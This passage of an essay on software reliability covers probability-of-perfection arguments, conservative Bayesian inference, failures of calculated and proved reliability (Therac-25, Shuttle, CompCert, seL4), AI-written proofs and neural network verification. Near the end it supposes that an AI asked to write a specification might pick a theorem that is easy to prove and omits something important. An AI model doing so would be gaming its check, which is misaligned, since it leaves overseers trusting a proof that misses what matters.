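One reader replied that many statistical methods also produce what is essentially a proof, for example that the probability of a failure existing is at most 10^-100, and asked why this wouldn't be enough. Another reader answered, partly as a joke, that a civilisation that turned 1% of the universe into computers might make 10^40 inventions as important as advanced AI, which would raise the total risk to 10^-60. More seriously, the same reader added that the hardware running any theorem prover fails far more often than once in 10^100 times. The first reader said the bound could easily be tightened to 10^-400.

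The size of the exponent is irrelevant because all these figures are values of P(X | A). A system with a bound of 10^-400 is no safer than one with a bound of 10^-100 if both have a one in a million chance of a wrong assumption. A formal proof also depends on its assumptions, so choosing between a proof and a statistical bound requires comparing how likely their assumptions are to be wrong.

Another comment in the discussion suggested a statistical method that doesn't add a separate risk at each step. Suppose an AI has a score between 0 and 1, where 0 means a permanent catastrophe. If no rewrite lowers the expected score, the expected score after any number of rewrites is at least the starting score. The score can't exceed 1, so the chance that it is still above 0 is at least its expected value. An AI that starts at 0.999 therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of ever causing a catastrophe,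 even if every rewrite carries some risk.

The mathematics is correct, but the person who spelled it out thought it restated the problem more than solved it. Someone still has to show that no rewrite lowers the expected score. Another participant doubted that testing could show this, because test results stop being reliable when the AI enters a situation unlike those tested.

### The probability of perfection

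Reliability researchers have found a way to include doubt about an argument in the calculation. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a program perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters. An assessor can't be certain that a program is perfect but can assign a probability to it, based on the proof, the tests and how simple the program is.

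A valid proof doesn't guarantee that a program is perfect in this sense, because its specification may allow something dangerous. A program can break a minor requirement and still be perfect, as long as the breach never causes a critical failure.

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which has two protection systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible that it had no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby thought an assessor might reasonably believe that its design had no faults, and they wanted to know how to combine that belief with the failure probability of the primary system.

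The complex system, A, has probability p_A of failing on a random demand, and the simple one, B, has probability p_B of being imperfect. The reactor is in danger only if both fail on the same demand, which can't happen if B is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability of a joint failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect, which is p_A × p_B.

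This multiplication is valid because whether B is perfect doesn't depend on the demand. Learning that B has a fault somewhere therefore doesn't change the probability that A will fail on a given demand. Two ordinary programs, by contrast, tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

In the earlier example, two ordinary programs each had a failure probability of 10^-3 but failed together with probability 10^-4. If a simple program with a 10^-3 probability of being imperfect replaces one of them, the probability of a joint failure is at most 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6, even if an imperfect version would fail on every input where the other program fails.

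The 10^-6 is an average over the programs that B's makers might have produced. If the one they did produce has a fault, the pair may be no more reliable than A alone for as long as that program is in use. If a hundred power stations use the same B, they all share the fault.

An assessor also has to estimate p_A and p_B, and the two estimates may not be independent. For example, someone who sees A fail in a test may wonder whether the makers misunderstood the requirements for both systems. Suppose there is an even chance that the makers understood them. If they did, p_A is 10^-4 and p_B is 10^-3. If they didn't, p_A is 10^-2 and p_B is 10^-1. Multiplying the two averages gives about 0.00026, but the correct average of the product is 0.0005, almost twice as much.

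Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term *C* for the chance of a problem common to both systems, such as a mistake in the safety requirements. They pessimistically assume that the pair always fails if there is such a problem, so the bound becomes *C* + p_A × p_B. They suggest 10^-5 for *C*, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. With a p_A of 10^-3 and a p_B of 10^-2, the total is 2 × 10^-5. If both were 10^-4, their product would be only 10^-8, but the total would still be about 10^-5.

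They also describe a rule by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that doesn't require independent estimates. If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10^-4 and 90% confident that p_B is below 10^-4, they can be 85% confident that the pair's failure probability is below 10^-8. That leaves a 15% chance that the claim is false. If the failure probability in that case were 10^-4, the overall figure would be about 1.5 × 10^-5.

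The estimates are easier to keep separate when they come from different kinds of evidence. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, apply the method to control programs that must finish each task by a deadline. They measure the complex program's running times to estimate how often it misses deadlines. For the simple program, they use models of the code and the processor to calculate the longest time each task could take. They argue that a mistake in the measurements gives no reason to expect a mistake in the calculation. But both programs would be unsafe if the engineers set the deadlines too late, so somebody has to check the deadlines separately.

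*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends this approach from perfect programs to "quasi-perfect" ones, which fail so rarely that the difference has no practical importance.

### Combining a belief with a test

An assessor can also combine a single program's probability of perfection with a failure-free test. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that a program is perfect, but has no opinion about how often it would fail if it weren't. The program then handles 10,000 demands without a failure.

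Let *x* be the failure probability of the program if it is imperfect. The chance that an imperfect program passes the test is (1 − *x*)^10,000, while a perfect program always passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the program fails on the next demand is

0.1 × *x* × (1 − *x*)^10,000 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *x*)^10,000)

The answer depends on *x*, which the assessor doesn't know:

| Failure probability if imperfect (*x*) | Chance of passing the test if imperfect | Belief in perfection after the test | Chance of failure on the next demand |
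|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 0.005% | 99.9995% | 5 × 10^-9 |
| 10^-4 | 37% | 96.1% | 3.9 × 10^-6 |
| 10^-5 | 90% | 90.9% | 9 × 10^-7 |
| 10^-6 | 99% | 90.1% | 1 × 10^-7 |

If *x* is large, the program would almost certainly have failed the test. If *x* is very small, the program probably won't fail on the next demand. The worst case is in between, at an *x* of about 1.04 × 10^-4, where the failure probability is 3.9 × 10^-6.

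This method is called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation fills in the rest in the most pessimistic way. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for assessors who can say how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of several ranges. They prove that for any way of spreading the belief within a range, there is a single value that gives the same answer when all the belief is placed on it. The search for the worst case therefore only has to cover single values, as in the table.

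A shortcut gives an upper limit on the failure probability. For a test of *n* demands, *x* × (1 − *x*)^*n* is never more than about 0.37/*n*, and the denominator is at least 0.9, so the failure probability is at most (0.1/0.9) × 0.37/*n*. For 10,000 demands, this limit is 4.1 × 10^-6. An assessor with other beliefs replaces 0.1/0.9 with their own odds against perfection.

The test alone supports a much weaker claim. The 3/*n* rule gives a 95% upper bound of 3 × 10^-4, but this is not the chance of failure on the next demand. A fairer comparison is with an assessor who starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely. After 10,000 failure-free demands, this assessor puts the chance of failure on the next demand at one in 10,002, about 25 times the figure of the assessor who was 90% sure of perfection. A fully pessimistic assessor with no belief in perfection gets no useful bound,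 since the program might fail almost every time and have passed the test by extraordinary luck.

The belief helps even more over long periods. The earlier assessor who knew almost nothing could give a system only even odds of running without failure for as long again as it already had. Under Salako and Muhammad's solution, someone who starts out 90% sure that the program is perfect can give at least a 97% chance that it handles another 10,000 demands without a failure. This chance never falls below 90%, however many demands follow, because a perfect program never fails.

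*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the method for calculating how confident an assessor can be that the failure probability is below a certain bound. For a bound of 3 × 10^-4, the most pessimistic assumption is that an imperfect program fails slightly more often than that. An assessor with a 90% belief that the program is perfect can then be 99.5% confident in the bound, compared with 95% from the test alone. Salako and Muhammad warn that the worst case for one claim may not be the worst for another. They also cite work showing that even small correlations between successive demands can change the results considerably.

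The method also removes one of the guesses from Ord's formula. In the example at the start of this section, the engineers calculated a failure probability of 10^-18, there was a one in 1,000 chance that their argument was flawed, and they guessed that the system would fail on 1% of demands if it was. If the system then handles 10,000 demands without a failure, that guess is almost certainly wrong, because such a system would have failed about a hundred times. Even in the worst case, the total falls from 10^-5 to about 3.7 × 10^-8, which neither the calculation nor the test could justify alone.

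This works only for flaws that the test can reveal. The assessor has to allow separately for other flaws, such as a mistaken specification, as Littlewood and Rushby do with *C*.

### Where the 90% comes from

The 90% is a judgement, because nobody has counted how many programs of this kind are perfect. An assessor who wants to approve a program can therefore choose a higher number. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience of estimating probabilities of imperfection, so they used a cautious 10^-2 in their own example.

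The result doesn't depend very much on the exact figure of 90%. If the assessor is only 50% sure that the program is perfect, the worst case after 10,000 failure-free demands is 2.8 × 10^-5. This is seven times as high as with 90%, but still less than a third of the one in 10,002 from the test alone. People who disagree about the 90% can therefore put in their own figure and see whether it changes the decision. Someone who simply accepts a calculated 10^-18 is also making a judgement, because they are treating the argument as certainly sound, which is much harder to defend than being 90% sure.

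Assessors can also look for evidence in the operating records of earlier, similar systems, as *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes. As a rough illustration, suppose a company has built eight such systems and all of them were perfect. If every rate of success was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the ninth is also perfect is nine in ten. But a system that has never failed may still have a fault that nobody has triggered, so the records support somewhat less than 90%. Assessors also have to judge whether the new system is similar enough to the old ones.

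A single failure in testing also disproves the assessor's judgment that the channel is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel rather than repair it and keep the claim of perfection.

None of this justifies a figure like 10^-18. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 10^-2 and 10^-4 credible. After 10,000 failure-free demands, the worst-case failure probability is then between 3.7 × 10^-7 and 3.7 × 10^-9, not counting common causes. To claim 10^-9 after the same test, an assessor would have to be about 99.997% sure that the program is perfect.

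## How calculated and proved reliability has held up in built systems

If assessors are 99.9% sure that each of a thousand programs is free of dangerous faults, they should be wrong about one of them. Nobody has checked such judgments against outcomes for that many programs. But in some well-documented cases, engineers calculated a failure probability or proved a system correct, and other people later found out how the system behaved.

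### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. The X-ray mode needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous overdose. Such machines traditionally had hardware interlocks to prevent this, but AECL replaced many of them with software checks.

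*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a safety analysis that AECL carried out in March 1983. AECL's engineers drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to its possible causes and combines their probabilities. They put the probability of "Computer selects wrong energy" at 10^-11 and that of "Computer selects wrong mode" at 4 × 10^-9, and justified neither number. They assumed that testing had reduced the programming errors and left any remaining ones out, so the analysis included only computer failures caused by faulty components or random disturbances.

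Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses from Therac-25 radiation therapy machines, of which only eleven existed. A hospital physicist estimated that the first patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a typical treatment is about 200. The calculated probability of 10^-11 may have been reasonable for hardware faults, but it didn't include the software errors that injured people.

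Testing couldn't have justified the figure either. AECL's quality assurance manager said the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but later clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even with no failures, that would support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about one per 1,000 hours.

AECL couldn't reproduce the second overdose, but suspected a faulty switch on the turntable. Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more likely cause. AECL redesigned the switch system and claimed that this had cut the hazard rate by a factor of at least 100,000, though it admitted it wasn't sure what had caused the accident, and there were four more overdoses after the redesign.

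The Therac-20, an older machine, had related software faults, but they injured nobody because it still had its hardware interlocks. This is good evidence for having a second barrier that doesn't depend on the software.

After the accidents, AECL reanalyzed the machine and assigned software events a failure rate of 10^-4 per hour, based on the machine's record. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* objects that a single rate for every kind of software error makes as little sense as a single rate for everything that can go wrong with a car. The objection is fair, but the new number was at least the right order of magnitude. If each machine ran for 2,000 hours a year, eleven of them would have about two software events a year at this rate. The actual overdoses occurred at a rate of between three and four a year.

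AECL also hired a consultant to read the most critical code. The consultant found no path through the scanning and energy selection code that would make it fail, but the code was too complex for this finding to give much confidence. AECL therefore added interlocks that worked independently of the computer. It could justify adding them without knowing how reliable the software was.

### The Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors

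The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

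People disagreed almost as widely about the chance that the main engines would make a mission fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own rough estimate from the test record. The engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. A mission takes about 500 seconds of engine time, so this gives a 1 in 500 chance of a surprise per engine per mission, not counting the problems engineers already knew about but hadn't solved.

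To estimate the reliability of the solid-fuel boosters, the range safety officer, Louis Ullian, studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for crewed flights they used engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. They therefore seem to have based the figure of 1 in 100,000 more on how safe a crewed vehicle ought to be than on calculation.

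Officials also misread the warning signs. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, once to a third of the seal's radius. An experiment had shown that a seal failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to erode. He argued that any erosion showed that NASA didn't understand how the seals behaved, and that the next flight might erode them three times as deeply. A failed seal destroyed Challenger on the Shuttle's 25th flight.

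NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights before it retired the fleet in 2011. If the chance of a loss had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the probability of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been about 40%.

A detailed calculation from the design would have come much closer to the true risk than the managers did, but would still have been too low. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) recalculated the risk at earlier dates, using a model that included the lessons of 30 years of flights. The risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, and fell substantially only after accidents had revealed its causes. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) puts the recalculated risk for the first flight at 1 in 12. This may be a little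 too pessimistic, since it implies only about a 12% chance that the first 24 flights would all succeed. The paper then removed what NASA had learned from its two accidents, and concluded that the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found.

They found a similar gap for nuclear reactors. The first full risk assessment of American reactors, the Reactor Safety Study, predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. By 2014 there had been three in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide (at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), four times the predicted rate. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known risk. The Reactor Safety Study hadn't allowed for the poor instruments at Three Mile Island, and the operators' errors at Chernobyl were outside the scope of any analysis at the time. Three accidents are too few to give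 an exact ratio, and the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl wasn't of an American design. But if the predicted rate had applied everywhere, the chance of three or more core melts would have been only about 4%.

Multiplying every calculated failure probability by five or ten might work for probabilities like the Shuttle's, but not for very small ones, where a single overlooked cause can be many thousands of times as likely as all the causes the engineers included combined, as with the common cause in the detector example.

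### Broken security proofs

Cryptographers who call a scheme provably secure don't give a failure probability, but researchers have found ways to break some of these schemes. Two examples discussed earlier are Rabin's scheme, which is much easier to break if the attacker can get chosen messages decrypted, and the 2007 signature scheme, whose proof had a mistake.

MIRI also describes attacks that use information the designers hadn't realized attackers could get. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to attack an early version of the RSA encryption system by studying its error messages. Each time the system rejects a badly formed message, the attacker learns a little about the decrypted message, and by sending many altered versions the attacker can eventually recover the original. Others have broken encryption by measuring the power a computer uses, or the radiation it gives off, while it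 works with the key. Security proofs usually rest on the assumption that a computer gives out only its answers, so they don't cover these attacks.

Of these cases, only the 2007 scheme failed because of a mistake in the proof itself. A proof checker would have caught that mistake, but it wouldn't have shown that error messages or power consumption needed attention.

MIRI's position on AI is that a system proved correct might work, and that a system without a proof definitely won't. The first claim fits the history of cryptography well, but the second is much stronger than that history supports. RSA has protected people's data for decades, even though nobody has proved that breaking it is as hard as factoring.

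### Proof in place of testing at Intel

In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. Intel estimated that this happened for about one in nine billion random pairs of numbers, so a tester who tried a billion random pairs would have had about a 10% chance of finding the fault. The fault cost Intel $475 million, according to *Machines Reasoning About Machines* (Moore, 2015).

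Its competitor AMD was then designing a processor called the K5. In 1995, before AMD made the chip, Moore and two colleagues proved that its division method always gives the correctly rounded answer. The proof needed 1,200 intermediate results. Moore calculates that testing every case on the Tianhe-2 supercomputer would have taken 8 × 10^24 years. For later chips, AMD also ran hundreds of millions of tests to compare the mathematical model of the design with its usual simulation. These tests were sensible because a proof about the model applies to the design only if the model is accurate.

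Intel used formal proof mainly as an addition to testing until it designed the Core i7. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, describes how Intel made proof the main method for that processor's execution cluster, the part that carries out the calculations for over 2,700 basic operations. An ordinary simulation sets every input wire to 0 or 1 and calculates the outputs, but a single operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs, far too many to test this way. A symbolic simulation can instead leave an input as a variable, such as *a*, and produce a formula for each output. The formula "*a* and *b*" covers all four combinations of two inputs. The engineers then check that the formulas agree with the specification for every value of the variables.

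Some operations, such as division, were too complex to simulate all at once, so the engineers split them into steps. They also had to prove that the cluster's internal state stays within the limits that the other proofs assumed. To do this, they wrote an invariant with about 800 parts.

The engineers dropped the usual random testing for coverage, in which testers list every interesting situation they can think of and try to trigger them all. They kept some simpler tests from early in the project. Other teams still simulated the whole chip, and the engineers used these runs to check the assumptions of their proofs automatically, correcting many of them as a result. But the whole-chip simulation ran at only two or three cycles a second, compared with 2.66 billion on the finished processor. All the simulation on Intel's servers amounted to at most a few minutes of running one real chip.

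Three faults in the execution cluster reached the first manufactured chips, fewer than for any other cluster, and Intel fixed them before the processor went on sale. Whole-chip testing had caught two others that the proofs had missed. In three of these five cases the specification was wrong. For example, the cluster correctly followed an agreed procedure for reporting an error, but the procedure led to the wrong error message. In the other two cases the engineers hadn't finished the relevant proof.

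This is a strong result for proof, though arithmetic is close to the ideal subject for it. Mathematicians agree on what division means, and Moore notes that hardware companies also have clearer specifications than most software companies and pay more for mistakes. He describes a fault at another chip maker, Centaur, that only 4 of 2^160 possible tests would have revealed. Finding it with a billion random tests a second would have taken around 10^31 years. Someone using random inputs would almost certainly never encounter such a fault, but an attacker could look for it.

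By 2018, Intel had been verifying the execution clusters of virtually all its Core processors for many years, according to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021). Its specifications required correct answers but did not cover secrecy. That year, researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two ways to read secret data from the traces that a processor's work leaves behind. When Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) used the same verification method to look for leaks, they found potential ones in the execution cluster that nobody had known about.

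### A verified compiler under random testing

A compiler translates human-readable code into processor instructions. A bug in the compiler can make a correct program give wrong answers. CompCert's developers proved that the instructions their C compiler produces behave as the original program should.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. The testers compile each program with several compilers, run the compiled versions and compare the results. If one result differs from the majority, the compiler that produced it is probably at fault.

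In three years, Yang and colleagues reported over 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert also mistranslated programs, but the faults were outside its verified parts. Six were in the front end, the first stage of translation, which the proof didn't yet cover. In one, CompCert mishandled a minus sign and so got a comparison between −1 and another number wrong. Two more arose because the description of the PowerPC processor left out a size limit on certain numbers in the instructions. CompCert could therefore produce instructions that don't exist, which the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected.

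In the middle stage, compilers rearrange a program to make it faster. Yang and colleagues found no faults in this stage of CompCert, although it was where they had found most of the bugs in GCC, a widely used free compiler. CompCert's developer responded to the reports by extending the proof to more of the front end. The testers then tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations.

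It has since become much harder to find mistakes this way in GCC and another free compiler, Clang. Regehr, one of the creators of Csmith, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and found no problems, while GCC made one mistake. In a second million, with CompCert 2.1, none of the three compilers made a mistake. By the 3/*n* rule, the second run gives all three the same upper bound of about three wrong translations per million Csmith programs. By then, their developers had had years to fix the bugs that Csmith found.

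Csmith testing no longer distinguishes between the compilers, but the proof still does, because it covers programs that Csmith doesn't generate. In 2011, for example, Csmith generated no programs with strings, recursion or decimal fractions. A company whose programs use such features can learn a good deal from the proof but little from a compiler's clean record in Csmith tests.

Yang and colleagues also found no sign that unrelated compilers fail together, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. They never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result for a test program. They suspect this is because most bugs are in the middle stage, where compilers represent programs in very different ways. If so, diversity helps when the designs really differ.

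### Where the faults were

The most ambitious proof of a working program from that period is probably the one for seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel is the central program that controls which other programs may use the memory and the hardware. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof that seL4's C code meets its specification. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the proof work found another 144. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of low-level code were correct.

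In a later trial for DARPA, the American defence research agency, professional attackers started with control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer, which ran on seL4, but couldn't get from there into the flight controls. This supports the claim that seL4 keeps programs apart, but a few weeks of attacks by one team can't show that the probability of failure is very small.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They read and tested the code and found 16 faults, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the verified logic for coordinating the computers. Eleven were in the code that connects this logic to the network, files and operating system. The proofs relied on assumptions about this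 connecting code that were false.

Counting the faults in Intel's cluster, CompCert's wrong translations and Fonseca's three systems together gives the following picture:

| System | Specification or model | Code without a finished proof | Verification tools | Finished proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core i7 execution cluster | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| CompCert | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Three distributed systems | 3 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
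| Total | 8 | 19 | 2 | 0 |

The two faults in verification tools could let a faulty program pass as verified. The other faults arose because people had proved the wrong thing or had not proved the relevant part. If the 29 faults were a random sample, the zero in the last column would suggest that at most about 10% of the faults in such systems come from mistakes in finished proofs. They aren't a random sample, but the pattern fits what one would expect from machine-checked proofs.

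An engineer with a limited testing budget should therefore focus on testing the specification and the boundary with unverified code. Testing is also much more likely to find faults there, because many of them are common enough to detect.

### Processors that miscalculate

All these proofs assume that the processor executes its instructions correctly. Google recently estimated that about one in 1,000 of its chips gives wrong results without reporting an error. Operators of large data centres had described the problem some years earlier.

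In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Harish Dixit and colleagues at Facebook traced the disappearance of some files to a single faulty processor. A program that unpacked compressed files first calculated each file's size, and for certain inputs the processor got this wrong. For example, it calculated 1.1^52 correctly but gave 0 for 1.1^53, which is about 156. When the calculated size was zero, the program treated the file as empty and skipped it.

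*Cores that don't count* (2021), by Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google, describes a faulty processor core that made mistakes when encrypting data and matching mistakes when decrypting it. A test that encrypted and then decrypted a message on that core would have returned the original message. The fault showed only when another machine decrypted the data and produced nonsense.

A check on a second machine would have caught this, as with the primality test, but no proof about the encryption program would have prevented it. Neither case shows that hardware errors are more common than software errors in ordinary programs.

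### What a proof costs

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, or roughly half a working day per line. About nine person-years of that went into methods and tools that other projects could reuse, and the team estimated that proving a second, similar kernel would take six. Intel's project also took about 20 person-years, or around one and a half working days per basic operation. Kaivola and colleagues thought the team was about the size of a normal testing team for such a cluster, perhaps slightly larger.

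The cost of formal proof was falling before AI could write proofs. Intel found the work considerably easier to repeat on later processors because it could reuse much of the code. At Centaur, according to Moore, the verification staff cost less than the licence fees the company had previously paid for testing software. Moore thinks formal proof has been expensive mainly because almost every project started from scratch.

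AI systems now write many of the proofs. By one guess, the formal proof for OpenAI's fluid-flow result cost a tenth of what human experts would have charged. The same reduction would cut seL4's 20 person-years to two. That comparison is optimistic, because a mathematical theorem often takes less than a page to state, while seL4's specification runs to thousands of lines, and somebody has to decide what those lines should require.

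Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, describes a more relevant example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). With little human guidance, Anthropic's Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. It also proved that compressing data and then decompressing it always returns the original. A few years earlier, this would have been a large project for specialists.

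The programmer Kiran Gopinathan then had an AI agent run a large number of test inputs through the new library. As he reported in a 2026 blog post, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. But it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on, and it could crash the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. AI had made the proof much less work, but both faults were still outside the proof, like most of those in the table.

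Making proofs easier also makes specification a larger share of the work. At Intel, much of the work on the basic operations went into specifying what each one should do. If specification and proof each take half the effort of a project, and AI cuts the proof effort to a tenth, the total effort falls by only 45%. Developers could have an AI write the specification too, but it might choose a theorem that is easy to prove and leaves out something important, and the proof checker would still accept the proof. A person therefore still has to read the theorem, but not the proof.

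The savings could still improve safety if developers use them to prove more of the system correct. CompCert's developer removed a source of faults by extending the proof to more of the front end, and this would be worthwhile for much more code if proofs took little work.

### Which cases get into the record

These cases can show how calculations and proofs go wrong, but not how often. Investigators examined the Therac-25's fault tree because the machine had injured people. Engineers may have written many other analyses with unjustified figures of 10^-11 for machines that have never hurt anyone, and nobody has had a reason to examine them. Some of those machines may also be dangerous, with a fault that hasn't yet been triggered.

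Famous accidents can be unrepresentative in other ways. Leveson and Turner note that the Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors. Most accidents involving computers came from mistakes in the requirements, such as overlooking a possible situation. Someone who knew only about the Therac-25 might conclude that proving the code correct would prevent most accidents.

The successes have the opposite bias. Intel engineers wrote the account of the Core i7, and a company has little reason to publish a verification project that it abandoned. Engineers also choose systems that suit proof, such as arithmetic circuits and compilers, and the people who do this work are unusually skilled, so a proved system may be reliable partly because of who built it. The Csmith results are less biased, because outsiders tested CompCert and had a strong incentive to find bugs in it.

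A fair test would record every failure probability when engineers calculate it, and then follow all the systems, whether or not they fail. It could also check probabilities that are too small to test one system at a time. For example, a thousand systems, each with a claimed failure probability of 10^-5 per year, should together produce about one failure in a hundred years. Two failures in the first year would be strong evidence that the claims were too optimistic as a group, even if nobody could tell which of the other figures were wrong.

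## What can be proved about trained neural networks

Anyone who has a trained network's weights can prove some things about it, even though nobody chose its structure. A network of fixed size does a fixed number of simple steps for every input, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such proofs, but there are usually far too many inputs to check one by one.

### How a network verifier works

In a simple network, each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds the results. If the total is positive, the neuron passes it on. Otherwise, it passes on zero. Engineers call this last step ReLU (rectified linear unit).

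In bound propagation, a verifier starts with a box of inputs, defined by a lowest and a highest value for each input. It then calculates the range of values each neuron can have, layer by layer, until it reaches the output. If the whole output range meets the specification, the network meets it for every input in the box.

For example, suppose a network measures how far apart two sensor readings, *u* and *v*, are, where both lie between 0 and 1. The network has two neurons, *a* = ReLU(*u* − *v*) and *b* = ReLU(*v* − *u*), and its output is *a* + *b*. The specification requires that the output never exceed 1.5.

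Both *u* − *v* and *v* − *u* lie between −1 and 1, so *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1. The upper bound on the output is therefore 2, which is too high to prove the specification. The bound is loose because the calculation doesn't use the fact that *a* and *b* can't both be positive.

The verifier can fix this by splitting the box into two cases. If *u* is at least as large as *v*, then *b* is zero and the output is *u* − *v*, which is at most 1. If *v* is larger, then *a* is zero and the output is again at most 1. These two cases cover every pair of readings, so the specification holds.

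Each neuron that the verifier splits can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons could have up to 2^300 cases (about 2 × 10^90), so verifiers try to get tighter bounds before they split. Let *z* be *u* − *v*. When *z* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the line (1 + *z*)/2. So *a* is at most (1 + *z*)/2 and *b* is at most (1 − *z*)/2. When we add these bounds, *z* cancels out, which shows that *a* + *b* is at most 1 without any splitting.

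In bigger networks, the gaps between the straight lines and the true values add up over the layers. The verifier then splits the problem into cases at the neurons that loosen the bound most, recalculates the bound for each case, and drops the cases it has proved. It also searches for an input that breaks the specification, since one is enough to disprove it. If it finds neither a proof nor such an input before time runs out, the question stays open. No known method avoids this in every case, because finding such an input is one of the hardest problems in NP.

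### From aircraft networks to image classifiers

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues first proved properties of neural networks of practical interest. They verified a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network has five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible advice. One specification is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

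Earlier methods split every neuron into its two cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) reports that this quickly made the search too large. Reluplex first treats the network as a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve, and then repairs the neurons where the solution breaks the ReLU rule. It splits a neuron only if repairs keep failing. This let it handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could, though some checks still took days and others never finished.

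Verifiers have improved a lot since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen tools on the same problems, and three of them answered all 186 questions about ACAS Xu within 116 seconds each. The competition has also grown since the year before, when *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams.

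The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It gave correct answers to 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, including these:

| Networks | Parameters | What must hold | Proved | Disproved | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Rules about the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
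| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Same | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
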